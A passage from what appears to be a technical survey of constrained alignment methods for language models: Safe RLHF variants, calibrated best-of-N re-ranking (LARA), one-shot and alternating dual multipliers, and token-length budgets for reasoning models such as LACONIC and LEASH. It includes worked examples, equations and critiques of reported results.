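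Adjusting the multiplier λ requires knowing whether the average cost is above the limit, but harm rankings only show which of two answers is worse. In the full algorithm, people therefore label new answers as safe or unsafe after every update. Because this is expensive, Du and colleagues fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 in their main experiments, so these models were trained with a constant penalty and no enforced limit. Their adaptive version starts from the λ = 2 model and reintroduces a cost model, using the one released with Safe RLHF. It took less than an hour of extra training on four graphics cards and improved the results considerably.

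Both versions outscored all the rival methods on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but scored below Beaver-v3 on the Safe RLHF test prompts. The method does save memory, but it still needs either a cost model or a steady supply of human labels to enforce a stated limit.

### Harmful answers behind a low average

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's answers, so, as with any constraint on an average, a model can meet the limit and still give some harmful answers. Suppose each harmful answer has a cost of 5 and each harmless one a cost of −5. A model that answers one prompt in five harmfully has an average cost of −3, which meets the limit that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds.

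The method of Chittepu and colleagues, HC-RLHF (for "high-confidence"), is one response to uncertainty about this average. It sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains on the rest under a stricter constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit. After training, it computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost from m test prompts:

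average + t·(standard deviation)/√m

The factor t depends on the permitted error rate. HC-RLHF returns the model only if this bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. With a permitted error rate of 10%, the chance that it returns a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every model passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. With only 30 trials, a method that failed 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of showing no failures. In single runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer better for helpfulness on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, it rated HC-RLHF's better on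 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, so a model can pass the test and still give many harmful answers. With 4,000 test prompts, an error rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 5, the safety margin is about 0.1. If harmful answers again have a cost of 5 and harmless ones a cost of −5, a model with 48% harmful answers has an average cost of −0.2 and passes a test with a limit of zero. The standard deviation term discourages such a mixture during training, but the final test does not rule it out.

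Chittepu and colleagues also trained the cost model on rankings alone, leaving the safety labels out of its loss. A cost of zero therefore need not match the annotators' line between safe and unsafe, which makes a guarantee that the average cost is below zero hard to interpret. They assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in training, but someone trying to get around the safety training will not.

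In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) address the hidden harm more directly with a method called RAD. It compares the new model's harm scores with the reference model's at every percentile, so the most harmful 1% of one model's answers are compared with the most harmful 1% of the other's. The new model is trained to score lower at every percentile. They report that RAD produced more harmless answers than Safe RLHF, including on the outside test HarmBench, while remaining competitive in helpfulness.

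However, the training constraint adds up the improvements across percentiles and counts any percentile that got worse as zero. A model could therefore satisfy it by making its safe answers even safer while its worst answers became more harmful. RAD can make this less likely by giving extra weight to the highest percentiles. A later section covers the direct alternative, which is to set a separate limit for each example.

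### Keywords and a fixed penalty on violations

All of these methods depend on the cost model to detect harm. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the original Safe RLHF cost model reacts to words instead of meaning. One of their prompts is a question about how a character in a novel could pick a lock. The cost model gave an unsafe rating to an answer that said this was unrealistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. It gave the same rating to a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical.

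They trace part of the problem to the rankings. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push the cost of the worst of several safe answers above zero. This argument doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison comes with two label terms, one for each answer, so an answer's label counts as often as its comparisons do. If all the answers are safe and the worst one has a cost of zero, each label term pushes its cost down with a force of one half, and each comparison with a lower-cost answer pushes it up with less force. The cost therefore settles below zero, at least if training can set each cost freely.

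Pandit and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, and human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 as safe, 86 of them correctly, so it wrongly flagged more than 600. The prompts came from the researchers' own test set, which includes many disguised harmful requests and sensitive words. But the cost model also did badly on XSTest, an outside benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound harmful. On one set of answers to those prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.32, compared with 0.96 for the new cost model and 0.92 for human judges.

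The original cost model's accuracy of about 86% on its own test data evidently does not carry over to other kinds of prompts. Under a constraint, false alarms raise the measured average cost, which raises the multiplier and pushes the language model to avoid sensitive subjects, even if its answers were already within the limit. Harm that the cost model misses has the opposite effect.

The replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without rankings. Dai and colleagues had found that a classifier's output worked much worse as a cost than their combined model's output. The two groups used different data and training objectives, so their results do not show whether leaving out the rankings helps.

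Pandit and colleagues also object that the multiplier needs tuning and guarantees the limit only on average over a run. They replace it with a fixed coefficient on violations:

maximise (average reward) − λ·max(0, average cost − ε)

The penalty is zero while the model stays within the harm limit. With the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tested, by contrast, training kept giving up helpfulness to reduce harm even when the model was already safe.

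The three passages from the start of the report show when such a penalty gives the same answer as the constraint. With a limit of 300 words, passage A is 200 words over, so it scores 0.90 − 2λ, where λ is again per 100 words. Passages B and C are within the limit and keep their scores of 0.70 and 0.60. B therefore wins whenever λ is above 0.10, although no fixed weight on total length could select it. In general, a solution that violates the limit may score higher on the primary objective than the best feasible solution. If λ is greater than the largest such gain per unit of excess, the penalty recovers the constrained solution and is called exact.

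When there is no duality gap, any λ above the optimal multiplier is large enough. The passages have a gap, so they need a λ of 0.10 instead of 0.075. A designer can therefore choose a λ safely above the optimal multiplier without knowing its exact value.

Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker theorem. It bounds the violation by roughly the largest possible reward divided by λ, so the bound never reaches zero. It also applies only to the best solution of the penalised problem, which PPO may not find. They chose λ by trying several values and keeping a moderate one, rather than by using the theorem, so the method still needs tuning.

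Setting λ very high makes training more sensitive to noise. The penalty switches on abruptly at the limit, and a noisy batch can appear to be over the limit when the true average is not. Each false violation pushes the model further inside the limit, and a larger λ makes the push stronger. The penalty also still applies to the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, so the model can still give some harmful answers while the average stays under the limit.

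People compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the new model won 59% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. Its safety advantage looked much larger on 120 disguised harmful requests, where it gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but the cost model used to train it also judged those answers. The new system changed both the cost model and the penalty, so we can't tell from these results which change helped. Separating the two effects would require a run with the new cost model and the old adaptive multiplier.

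## Choosing among sampled answers with a calibrated safety multiplier

Safe RLHF and its successors build the limit on harm into the language model's parameters, so a new limit means a new training run. A team that has a reward model and a cost model can avoid this by sampling several answers to each prompt and returning the one that scores best. This is best-of-N re-ranking, and it normally uses the reward alone. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, ranks the answers by

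r − λc

where r is an answer's reward and c is its cost. The language model itself does not change. A calibration on a small set of prompts finds the λ at which the average cost should meet the stated limit.

### From a search over policies to a search over one number

LARA starts from the same constrained problem as Safe RLHF, with the KL penalty written out. A policy π here is a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and the task is to

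maximise the average of r − β·KL(π, π_ref) subject to the average of c ≤ ε

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets how strongly the penalty holds π close to it. For a fixed λ, the best policy has a known formula:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β)/Z

It raises or lowers the reference model's probability for each answer y according to the combined score. Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

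The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r − λc = β·log(π_λ/π_ref) + β·log Z

Substituting this into the Lagrangian for any policy π cancels the reference model and leaves, apart from the constant λε,

β·log Z − β·KL(π, π_λ)

Only the second part depends on π. KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π_λ and the best value is β·log Z. DPO uses the same relation.

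The dual function is the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies at each λ. It equals the average of β·log Z over the prompts, plus λε, and the right multiplier minimises it. There is no duality gap as long as some policy stays strictly under the limit, because a policy may mix answers in any proportion. The KL penalty also prevents jumps like those between passages A and C, because a small change in λ changes the probabilities only slightly.

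### Two answers and a binary search

Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability. The first has reward 2 and cost 1, the second has reward 1 and cost −1, and β is 1. The combined scores are 2 − λ and 1 + λ, so the best policy gives the first answer with probability σ(1 − 2λ).

| λ | Probability of the first answer | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.46 |
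| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.91 |

A limit of 0 therefore requires λ = 0.5, and a limit of −0.5 requires λ of about 1.05. No finite λ brings the average to −1, because the first answer always has nonzero probability.

The average cost falls as λ rises in every such problem, because its slope is minus the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β, and a variance can't be negative. At λ = 0.5, the costs 1 and −1 are equally likely, so the variance is 1 and the slope is −1.

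This permits a binary search. For a limit of −0.5, a search over the range from 0 to 2 starts at the midpoint, 1. The average cost there is −0.46, which is too high, so λ must be above 1. At 1.5 the average is −0.76, which is lower than necessary, so λ must be below 1.5. Each trial halves the range, and ten trials narrow it to about 0.002. In Safe RLHF, a change to the multiplier affects costs only as the language model trains, whereas this search needs no training.

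As in Safe RLHF, a weak KL penalty makes the result sensitive to λ. In the example, an error of 0.05 in λ hardly matters when β = 1 but could shift the average cost by almost half a point when β = 0.1.

LARA samples answers from the reference model, since nobody can list every answer a real model might write. It scores them once and gives each a weight of exp((r − λc)/β), so trying another λ changes only the weights. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They then redrew the prompts at random 10,000 times, repeated the search for λ each time and took the 97.5th percentile of the results to err on the side of safety. The searches took about two minutes in total.

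### Results with 20 candidates

The experiments used two language models with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, both fine-tuned on Alpaca's instruction data. The reward and cost models learned from BeaverTails, a public set of human judgements on helpfulness and harm. For each prompt, the system sampled 20 answers and returned the one with the highest r − λc. With Llama, the researchers calibrated λ for a series of limits:

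| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost of the returned answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No λ is enough | – |

The returned answers met every feasible limit, usually with about 0.13 to spare. Ranking on reward alone already gave an average cost of −3.50, so the multiplier could lower it by only about one point. The λ needed for each further quarter-point reduction rose steeply, and at λ = 17.37 the reward has almost no influence on the choice. Re-ranking can at best return the least harmful of the 20 candidates, so if all 20 are harmful, the user gets a harmful answer whatever λ is.

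For their main comparison, the researchers set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, because Llama's answers already had a low average cost and Qwen's did not. The limits therefore reflect the costs each model could achieve, not a level of harm judged acceptable. The researchers also trained the cost model on rankings alone, so a cost of 0.8 has no clear meaning.

They then compared the methods on 1,024 test prompts, scoring the answers with separate reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF group. For Llama, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ of 0.6 had the best trade-off among methods that leave the language model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. With λ = 0 its answers were highly harmful, and raising λ to 2 made them less helpful and only slightly safer. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, had the best trade-off overall.

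GPT-4o-mini, rating the same answers from 1 to 10, also placed Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with λ. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's judging. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, so both ratings seem to have measured overall quality. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show the scoring models were right. They probably learned from labels much like those used to train the re-ranker's own scorers, and could share those scorers' mistakes. Human ratings at λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 would show whether users notice the difference.

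LARA saves the computation of training but adds computation to every request, which now needs 20 answers and 40 scores. For a busy service, the added computation could soon exceed that of one training run. LARA suits a team whose limits change often or that is still deciding which limit it wants.

### What the guarantee covers

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the calibrated λ is close to the ideal one if there are enough prompts and enough answers per prompt. For the two-answer example, with a search range of 0 to 2 and LARA's 2,000 prompts and 20 answers per prompt, the part of the error bound that depends on the number of prompts is about 0.2 at 95% confidence. The part that depends on the number of answers is about one million, although no cost in the example is above 1, and it grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β.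 The theorem applies only when the whole bound is small, so it gives no assurance at practical numbers of prompts and answers, and the table of limits is much better evidence.

Even with a perfect λ, only the reweighted distribution π_λ is guaranteed to meet the limit, and only on average. Best-of-N can break the limit because it always returns the top scorer, whereas π_λ gives lower scorers some probability too, although the paper presents best-of-N as a direct match for this theory. In the two-answer example, a limit of 0.2 needs λ = 0.30, which gives the first answer a score of 1.70 and the second 1.30. Best-of-20 then returns the first answer whenever it is among the candidates, which is practically always, so the average cost is 1 instead of 0.2. For a limit of −0.5, best-of-20 returns the second answer practically every time, which meets the limit but lowers the average reward from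 1.25 to 1.

Real prompts have many different answers, and the top answer changes at different values of λ for different prompts. The average over thousands of prompts therefore changes smoothly with λ, which is probably why LARA satisfied its constraints in practice. To remove the mismatch, a team can draw one of the 20 candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, which approaches π_λ as the number of candidates grows. Alternatively, it can keep best-of-20 and run the binary search on the answers this method would return for the calibration prompts. That search works too, because raising λ never makes the re-ranker choose an answer with a worse safety score from the same candidates.

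The match is even looser for methods that steer the model token by token (a token is the small piece of text a model writes at each step). The exact probability of the next token under π_λ depends on every way the answer could continue, which is too much to compute. The researchers call their λ a heuristic in this setting. They tested three such methods on Llama, and all three produced answers that were more harmless but less helpful than the reference model's. The two weakest were ARGS, which applies a scorer trained on complete answers to unfinished ones, and PARGS, which assumes that the beginning of a good answer is itself good. CD-Q did better because it learns to predict the score of the finished answer.

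Calibration also assumes that users will send prompts like those in the calibration set. LARA suggests that taking a high percentile of λ helps when they don't. But redrawing the same 2,000 prompts shows only how much λ varies by chance, not what would happen if users started asking more dangerous questions. The experiments don't test this case, because the calibration and test prompts both came from BeaverTails. The practical safeguard is to repeat the calibration on recent prompts, which requires generating and scoring 40,000 new answers but no training.

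### Fixing the multiplier before training

The same formula can guide training. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate λ from sampled answers, then train the language model once with λ fixed. The result is an ordinary model that writes one answer per request.

The limit is a margin b by which the trained model's average safety score (the cost with its sign reversed) must at least exceed the reference model's. A margin is useful when the cost model has no meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every cost doesn't change the difference between the two models' scores. However, a margin doesn't show whether the reference model was acceptably safe.

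For the training run, they take pairs of answers and label one of each pair as preferred, with the probability that a reward model would predict from the difference in combined score. DPO then trains the model on these artificial preferences. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this would produce π_λ. A second version replaces the reward and cost models with the probabilities of two DPO-trained models, one trained for helpfulness and one for safety. It did slightly worse because those probabilities predicted people's preferences less reliably.

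Huang and colleagues tested how well the calculation predicts the safety of the trained model. They used the Alpaca-7B model and the released Safe RLHF scorers, with 1,000 prompts and 128 answers to each, and trained a separate model for each of eight multipliers. Five of these cover the range:

| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
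| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The prediction was within the interval or at its edge for six of the eight models. The other two were somewhat safer than predicted. At λ = 0.10, the trained model was less safe than the reference model, because training for helpfulness with so little weight on safety makes harmful answers more likely.

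These measurements used the same scorers as training. Huang and colleagues prove that errors in the safety scorer reduce the true margin in proportion to their size, but the factor grows as the trained model moves away from the reference model. Scorer errors therefore matter more under a strict limit, which requires moving far from the reference model.

They also found that λ settled with about 600 prompts but came out too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict limits. This is probably because a small sample often misses rare safe answers that the formula would weight heavily, so the search raises λ to compensate. LARA's calibration used 20 answers per prompt, well below 100, although best-of-20 has no more candidates than that to choose from.

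### When the network can't match the formula

The formula for π_λ allows any probability distribution over answers, but a real network has a fixed number of parameters and can't produce every distribution. The trained model may therefore fail to meet the limit even if λ is exactly right for the ideal policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, measure this shortcoming with a number ν. For every policy, some setting of the network's parameters comes within ν of it, both in its probabilities and in its KL divergence from the reference model.

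They prove that restricting the search to real networks changes the best value of the Lagrangian by at most an amount proportional to ν. The error in the constrained quantity can be larger because its bound is proportional to √ν. In the two-answer example with a limit of 0 and λ = 0.5, a ν of 0.01 gives an error of at most 0.04 in the Lagrangian's value but up to 0.28 in the average cost. Cutting ν to a quarter reduces the first bound to 0.01 but the second only to 0.14. A model can therefore be nearly optimal on its training objective and still miss its limit by a noticeable amount.

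As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose alternating between training and measurement. Their method starts from the one-shot λ and trains the model for one pass over the data. It then samples 64 new answers from the trained model for each of 600 prompts, measures the actual safety gain and adjusts λ by the usual update rule. They ran four passes, again starting from Alpaca-7B and using the Safe RLHF scorers. They also ran the one-shot method for four passes, with λ fixed.

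| Required safety gain | One-shot: safety gain | Helpfulness gain | Alternating: safety gain | Helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 7.33 | 3.47 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 7.48 | 3.47 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 5.76 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 8.43 | 6.15 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 6.93 | 7.14 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 4.39 | 8.73 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 4.27 | 11.42 | 6.88 |

The alternating method met six of the seven requirements, and the one-shot method met two. The alternating method was more helpful at every level, and its average distance from the required gain was about 0.7 points, half that of the one-shot method. At a required gain of 9, however, it overshot by 2.4 points and the one-shot method by only 0.6. The alternating results for requirements of 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places, so they probably come from one model, or one entry is a mistake.

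The theory does not explain this advantage. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds for both methods, but the alternating method's bound on the constraint error is at least twice as large if the multipliers are similar. No one can measure ν for a real language model, either. A simpler explanation is that the alternating method checks the trained model's safety and corrects λ, while the one-shot method relies on a prediction.

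How useful that correction is depends on how accurate the prediction was. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a one-shot model predicted to gain 2.82 had a measured gain between 2.49 and 3.07. In the later study, which used the same starting model and scorers, a one-shot model that should have gained 3 points gained 0.35. The two groups used different training settings, including the number of passes, and part of the improvement may come from an unusually weak one-shot baseline.

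Alternating took about six hours per model, roughly two and a half hours more than one-shot training. Most of the extra time went to sampling and scoring new answers. A faster compromise would be to train once, measure the safety gain on new prompts, and adjust λ and retrain only if the model misses the limit.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B to meet minimum gains in both harmlessness and humour, using 14 combinations of requirements. When the requirement was 0.5 for each, the model gained 0.54 in harmlessness and 0.56 in humour. When the requirements were 0.3 for harmlessness and 1.2 for humour, it gained only 0.18 and 0.94. At least six of the 14 models missed one or both requirements, three of them by less than 0.04. Stricter requirements also reduced the gain in helpfulness, which rose by 1.11 when both requirements were 0.2 but did not rise when both were 1.0.

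## Token budgets for reasoning models

A program can count an answer's tokens exactly, whereas a limit on harm depends on a learned cost model that may be wrong. Length matters most for reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps help them solve hard problems, but every token takes more computation and keeps the user waiting. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write more than 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?"

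### How training lengthens answers

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need PPO's extra network for estimating advantages. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is

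(its reward − the group's average reward)/(the group's standard deviation)

The original version then divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers have an advantage of −1, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000. Each token contributes −0.001 in the short answer and only −0.00025 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this bias and also finds it in several open-source versions of PPO.

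Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones, so its net effect on length depends on how often the model is wrong. Consistent with this, *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) links hard training sets to growing length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. Some of the added length is therefore a by-product of the training arithmetic, and a length limit might remove it without reducing accuracy.

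### A budget for the average answer

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, state the limit as an average constraint:

maximise the average reward subject to average length ≤ B

where B is a budget in tokens. An average suits this purpose because an olympiad problem needs more steps than simple arithmetic.

The ordinary Lagrangian gives an answer of length L the score

reward − λ·(L − B)/B

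This linear penalty also rewards the model for every token below the budget. With B = 2,000 and λ = 0.5, an answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.75 if it is correct and −0.25 if it is wrong, while a wrong answer of a few tokens scores almost 0.5. If a serious attempt takes 3,000 tokens, it has a higher expected score than giving up immediately only when its chance of success is above about 75%. On harder problems, the model scores better on average by giving up.

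This would not matter if the multiplier λ were right, but λ can be too high while training is still adjusting it. Liu and colleagues saw the result when they trained a small mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens. Its answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens, and its training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, because short answers bring λ back down.

Their repair is to clip the cost at the budget:

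cost = max(0, (L − B)/B)

Answers within the budget are no longer penalised for length. In the example, giving up scores 0 instead of 0.5, so a 3,000-token attempt is worth making whenever its chance of success is above 25%.

The multiplier still follows the unclipped average through the usual update rule. If L̄ is the average length in the current batch, the update is

λ ← λ + η·(L̄/B − 1)

with λ kept between zero and a ceiling. With a budget of 2,000 and a dual step size η of 0.002, a batch that averages 3,000 tokens raises λ by 0.001. When λ reaches zero, training is ordinary GRPO again.

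With clipping, the cost in the model's score no longer matches the constraint. Suppose the model uses 1,000 tokens on an easy question and 3,000 on a hard one. The average is exactly 2,000, so the constraint holds, and the linear costs of −0.5 and 0.5 cancel out. Clipping changes these costs to 0 and 0.5, which removes the credit for the tokens saved on the easy question, so any positive λ still pushes the model to shorten the hard answer.

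Clipping made little difference for the small mathematics model, which finished with 37.2% accuracy and about 570 tokens under either cost. It made more difference for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which finished with 48.3% accuracy and 2,119 tokens under the clipped cost, and with 47.4% and 3,281 tokens under the linear one. The budget was 1,500 tokens in both runs.

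### Where the multiplier must stop

A very high multiplier can make a correct long answer score worse than a wrong short one, even with clipping. A correct answer of length L above the budget scores

1 − λ·(L − B)/B

which is positive only if λ is below B/(L − B). The worst case is the longest answer that training allows, L_max, so Liu and colleagues propose the ceiling B/(L_max − B). With B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000, the ceiling is 2,000/2,000, or 1. At that value, a correct 4,000-token answer scores 1 − 1 = 0, no more than a wrong answer within the budget. The multiplier must therefore stay slightly below 1 to keep the correct answer ahead.

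GRPO compares scores within a group, however, so an answer with a positive score can still have a negative advantage. Suppose a group has two correct answers of 1,000 tokens, one correct answer of 4,000 and one short wrong answer. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The long correct answer scores below the average of 0.625, so training makes it less likely. *DRPO* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a length penalty moves a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17, and warns that this discourages valid reasoning. Its method reduces the reward for long correct answers but never makes it negative.

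The objection is weaker below the ceiling, where wrong answers score at most 0. A long correct answer can then fall below the group's average only if the group also contains a shorter correct one, and in that case the budget is meant to discourage the longer answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, and half have a cost of 0 while the other half have a cost of 0.5. The scores are 1 and 1 − 0.5λ, and their standard deviation is 0.25λ. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1 for any positive λ, so the multiplier does not affect how strongly training shortens these answers.

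In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse this distortion for any mixture of rewards and costs. To correct it, they standardise the reward and the cost separately and then apply the multipliers. In the same group, the cost alone then gives +1 and −1, which λ scales down as intended. They report that this made training meet its constraints more closely in a simple grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. LACONIC still combines the reward and the cost before standardising.

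### A bound that allows half the accuracy to disappear

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the reward lost through clipping. The loss is at most the final multiplier times the average clipped cost of the best model that meets the budget. That cost is largest when answers are as uneven as possible. With a budget of 2,000 and a cap of 4,000, half of the answers could have 4,000 tokens and the other half none, which gives an average cost of 0.5. In general, the largest possible value is (L_max − B)/L_max. Multiplying it by the ceiling B/(L_max − B) leaves

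loss ≤ B/L_max

For LACONIC's main run, this is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5. Since the reward is 1 or 0, the theorem allows accuracy to fall by up to 50 percentage points, which is too loose a bound to be useful to a designer. The version with the actual multiplier is better, because a final λ of 0.1 would limit the loss to 5 points.

The proof also assumes that each update finds the best possible model for the current λ, that average length changes continuously with λ, and that some λ below the ceiling is high enough to meet the budget. If the last assumption fails, λ stays at its ceiling and the answers stay too long.

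### Results and the missed budgets

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with a budget of 2,000 tokens and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (DeepSeek-1.5B) with a budget of 1,500. They tested both on four sets of mathematics problems. Pass@1 is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly on a single attempt.

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B: pass@1 | Tokens | DeepSeek-1.5B: pass@1 | Tokens |
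|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.06 | 5,176 | 46.71 | 9,940 |
| GRPO, no length cost | 48.40 | 3,484 | 44.53 | 4,892 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.19 | 3,277 | 43.56 | 4,382 |
| Cap tightened in stages | 49.71 | 2,819 | 43.85 | 3,015 |
| LACONIC | 50.28 | 2,462 | 44.63 | 2,914 |

LACONIC shortened DeepScaleR's answers by more than half and lowered its score by 0.78 points. It shortened DeepSeek-1.5B's answers by 71% and lowered its score by 2.08 points. On general-knowledge and logic tests, the LACONIC-trained DeepScaleR used 44% fewer tokens than the GRPO-trained version and scored 0.57 points lower. Each training step was also 19% faster than with GRPO because the model generated fewer tokens.

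The multiplier explains only part of the reduction in length. GRPO without any length penalty produced 62% of the reduction for DeepScaleR and 72% for DeepSeek-1.5B. Every training run cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens, and an answer that reaches the cap before giving its result earns no reward. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that, in general, such caps make it unclear how much shortening comes from explicit length rewards. LACONIC's accuracy lead over GRPO is also less reliable than it looks, because about 1.3 of the 1.9 points on DeepScaleR come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

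Neither model met its training budget in the tests. DeepScaleR averaged 2,462 tokens against a budget of 2,000 (23% over), and DeepSeek-1.5B averaged 2,914 against 1,500, almost twice its budget. Training capped answers at 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed up to 32,000. An answer that would run to 20,000 tokens therefore counts as only 4,000 in the training average, and most of the excess has no effect on the multiplier.

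The overall token figure also depends on the mix of questions. DeepScaleR averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH, a set of standard competition problems, and 3,976 on AIME, and the overall figure gives each set equal weight. The results therefore do not show whether the budget would hold on new questions like those in training. Testing that would require questions held out from the training set and the same cap.

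### Which settings matter

Liu and colleagues varied the budget while keeping the other settings the same, and also replaced the adaptive multiplier with fixed ones. All these runs used DeepScaleR-1.5B.

| Budget | Multiplier | Pass@1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Adaptive | 50.28 | 2,462 |
| 1,750 | Adaptive | 49.11 | 2,410 |
| 1,500 | Adaptive | 48.33 | 2,119 |
| 1,000 | Adaptive | 47.05 | 1,643 |
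| 1,000 | Fixed at 0.001 | 46.76 | 3,396 |
| 1,000 | Fixed at 0.01 | 45.58 | 2,897 |
| 1,000 | Fixed at 0.05 | 41.53 | 1,528 |

Lowering the budget B always shortened the answers, so B can be used to control length, but length doesn't fall in proportion to it. Halving the budget shortened the test answers by only a third, and the overshoot grew from 23% to 64%. A team that needs answers to average 2,000 tokens in deployment would have to train with a lower budget and measure the resulting length.

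The adaptive multiplier did better than every fixed one, reaching an accuracy of 47.05 with 1,643 tokens. To match that token count, a fixed weight would probably have to lie between 0.01 and 0.05, where accuracy dropped from 45.58 to 41.53. The path of training may explain the difference, as in the robot experiments of Spoor and colleagues, because a fixed weight applies its full penalty from the first step.

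The dual step size had little effect. With a budget of 1,500, step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 gave pass@1 scores of 47.64 to 48.33 and token counts of 2,055 to 2,123. Halving the ceiling from 0.3 to 0.15 at the largest step size changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Both ceilings are well below the 0.6 that the formula gives for this budget, so these runs don't test the formula. A run with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and a budget of 1,000 used 1,096 tokens, compared with GRPO's 2,042, but its accuracy was 2.77 points lower.

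### Fixing something other than the average

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also limits average length. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents PALU, which instead minimises answer length while keeping accuracy above a floor. The Adaptive Length Penalty (Xiang and colleagues, 2025) sets no length limit and varies the penalty per token depending on the question.

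| Method | What the designer fixes | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| LACONIC | Average length | One multiplier for all questions |
| LEASH | Average length | One multiplier for all questions |
| PALU | Minimum success rate on each question | A length cap for each question |
| Adaptive Length Penalty | A global penalty coefficient | The penalty's weight on each question |

Like LACONIC, LEASH penalises only the excess over the target and updates its multiplier by the same rule, but it protects correct answers differently. It gives a correct answer a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, subtracts the length penalty, and clips the result to between −1 and 1. A correct answer therefore never scores below a wrong one, however large the multiplier. Wrong answers already have the minimum score, so the penalty affects only correct ones.

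Li and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens in both training and testing, which removes one of the uncertainties in LACONIC's results. They started from DeepSeek-1.5B and the stronger Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and compared each adaptive run with one run that used a constant multiplier.

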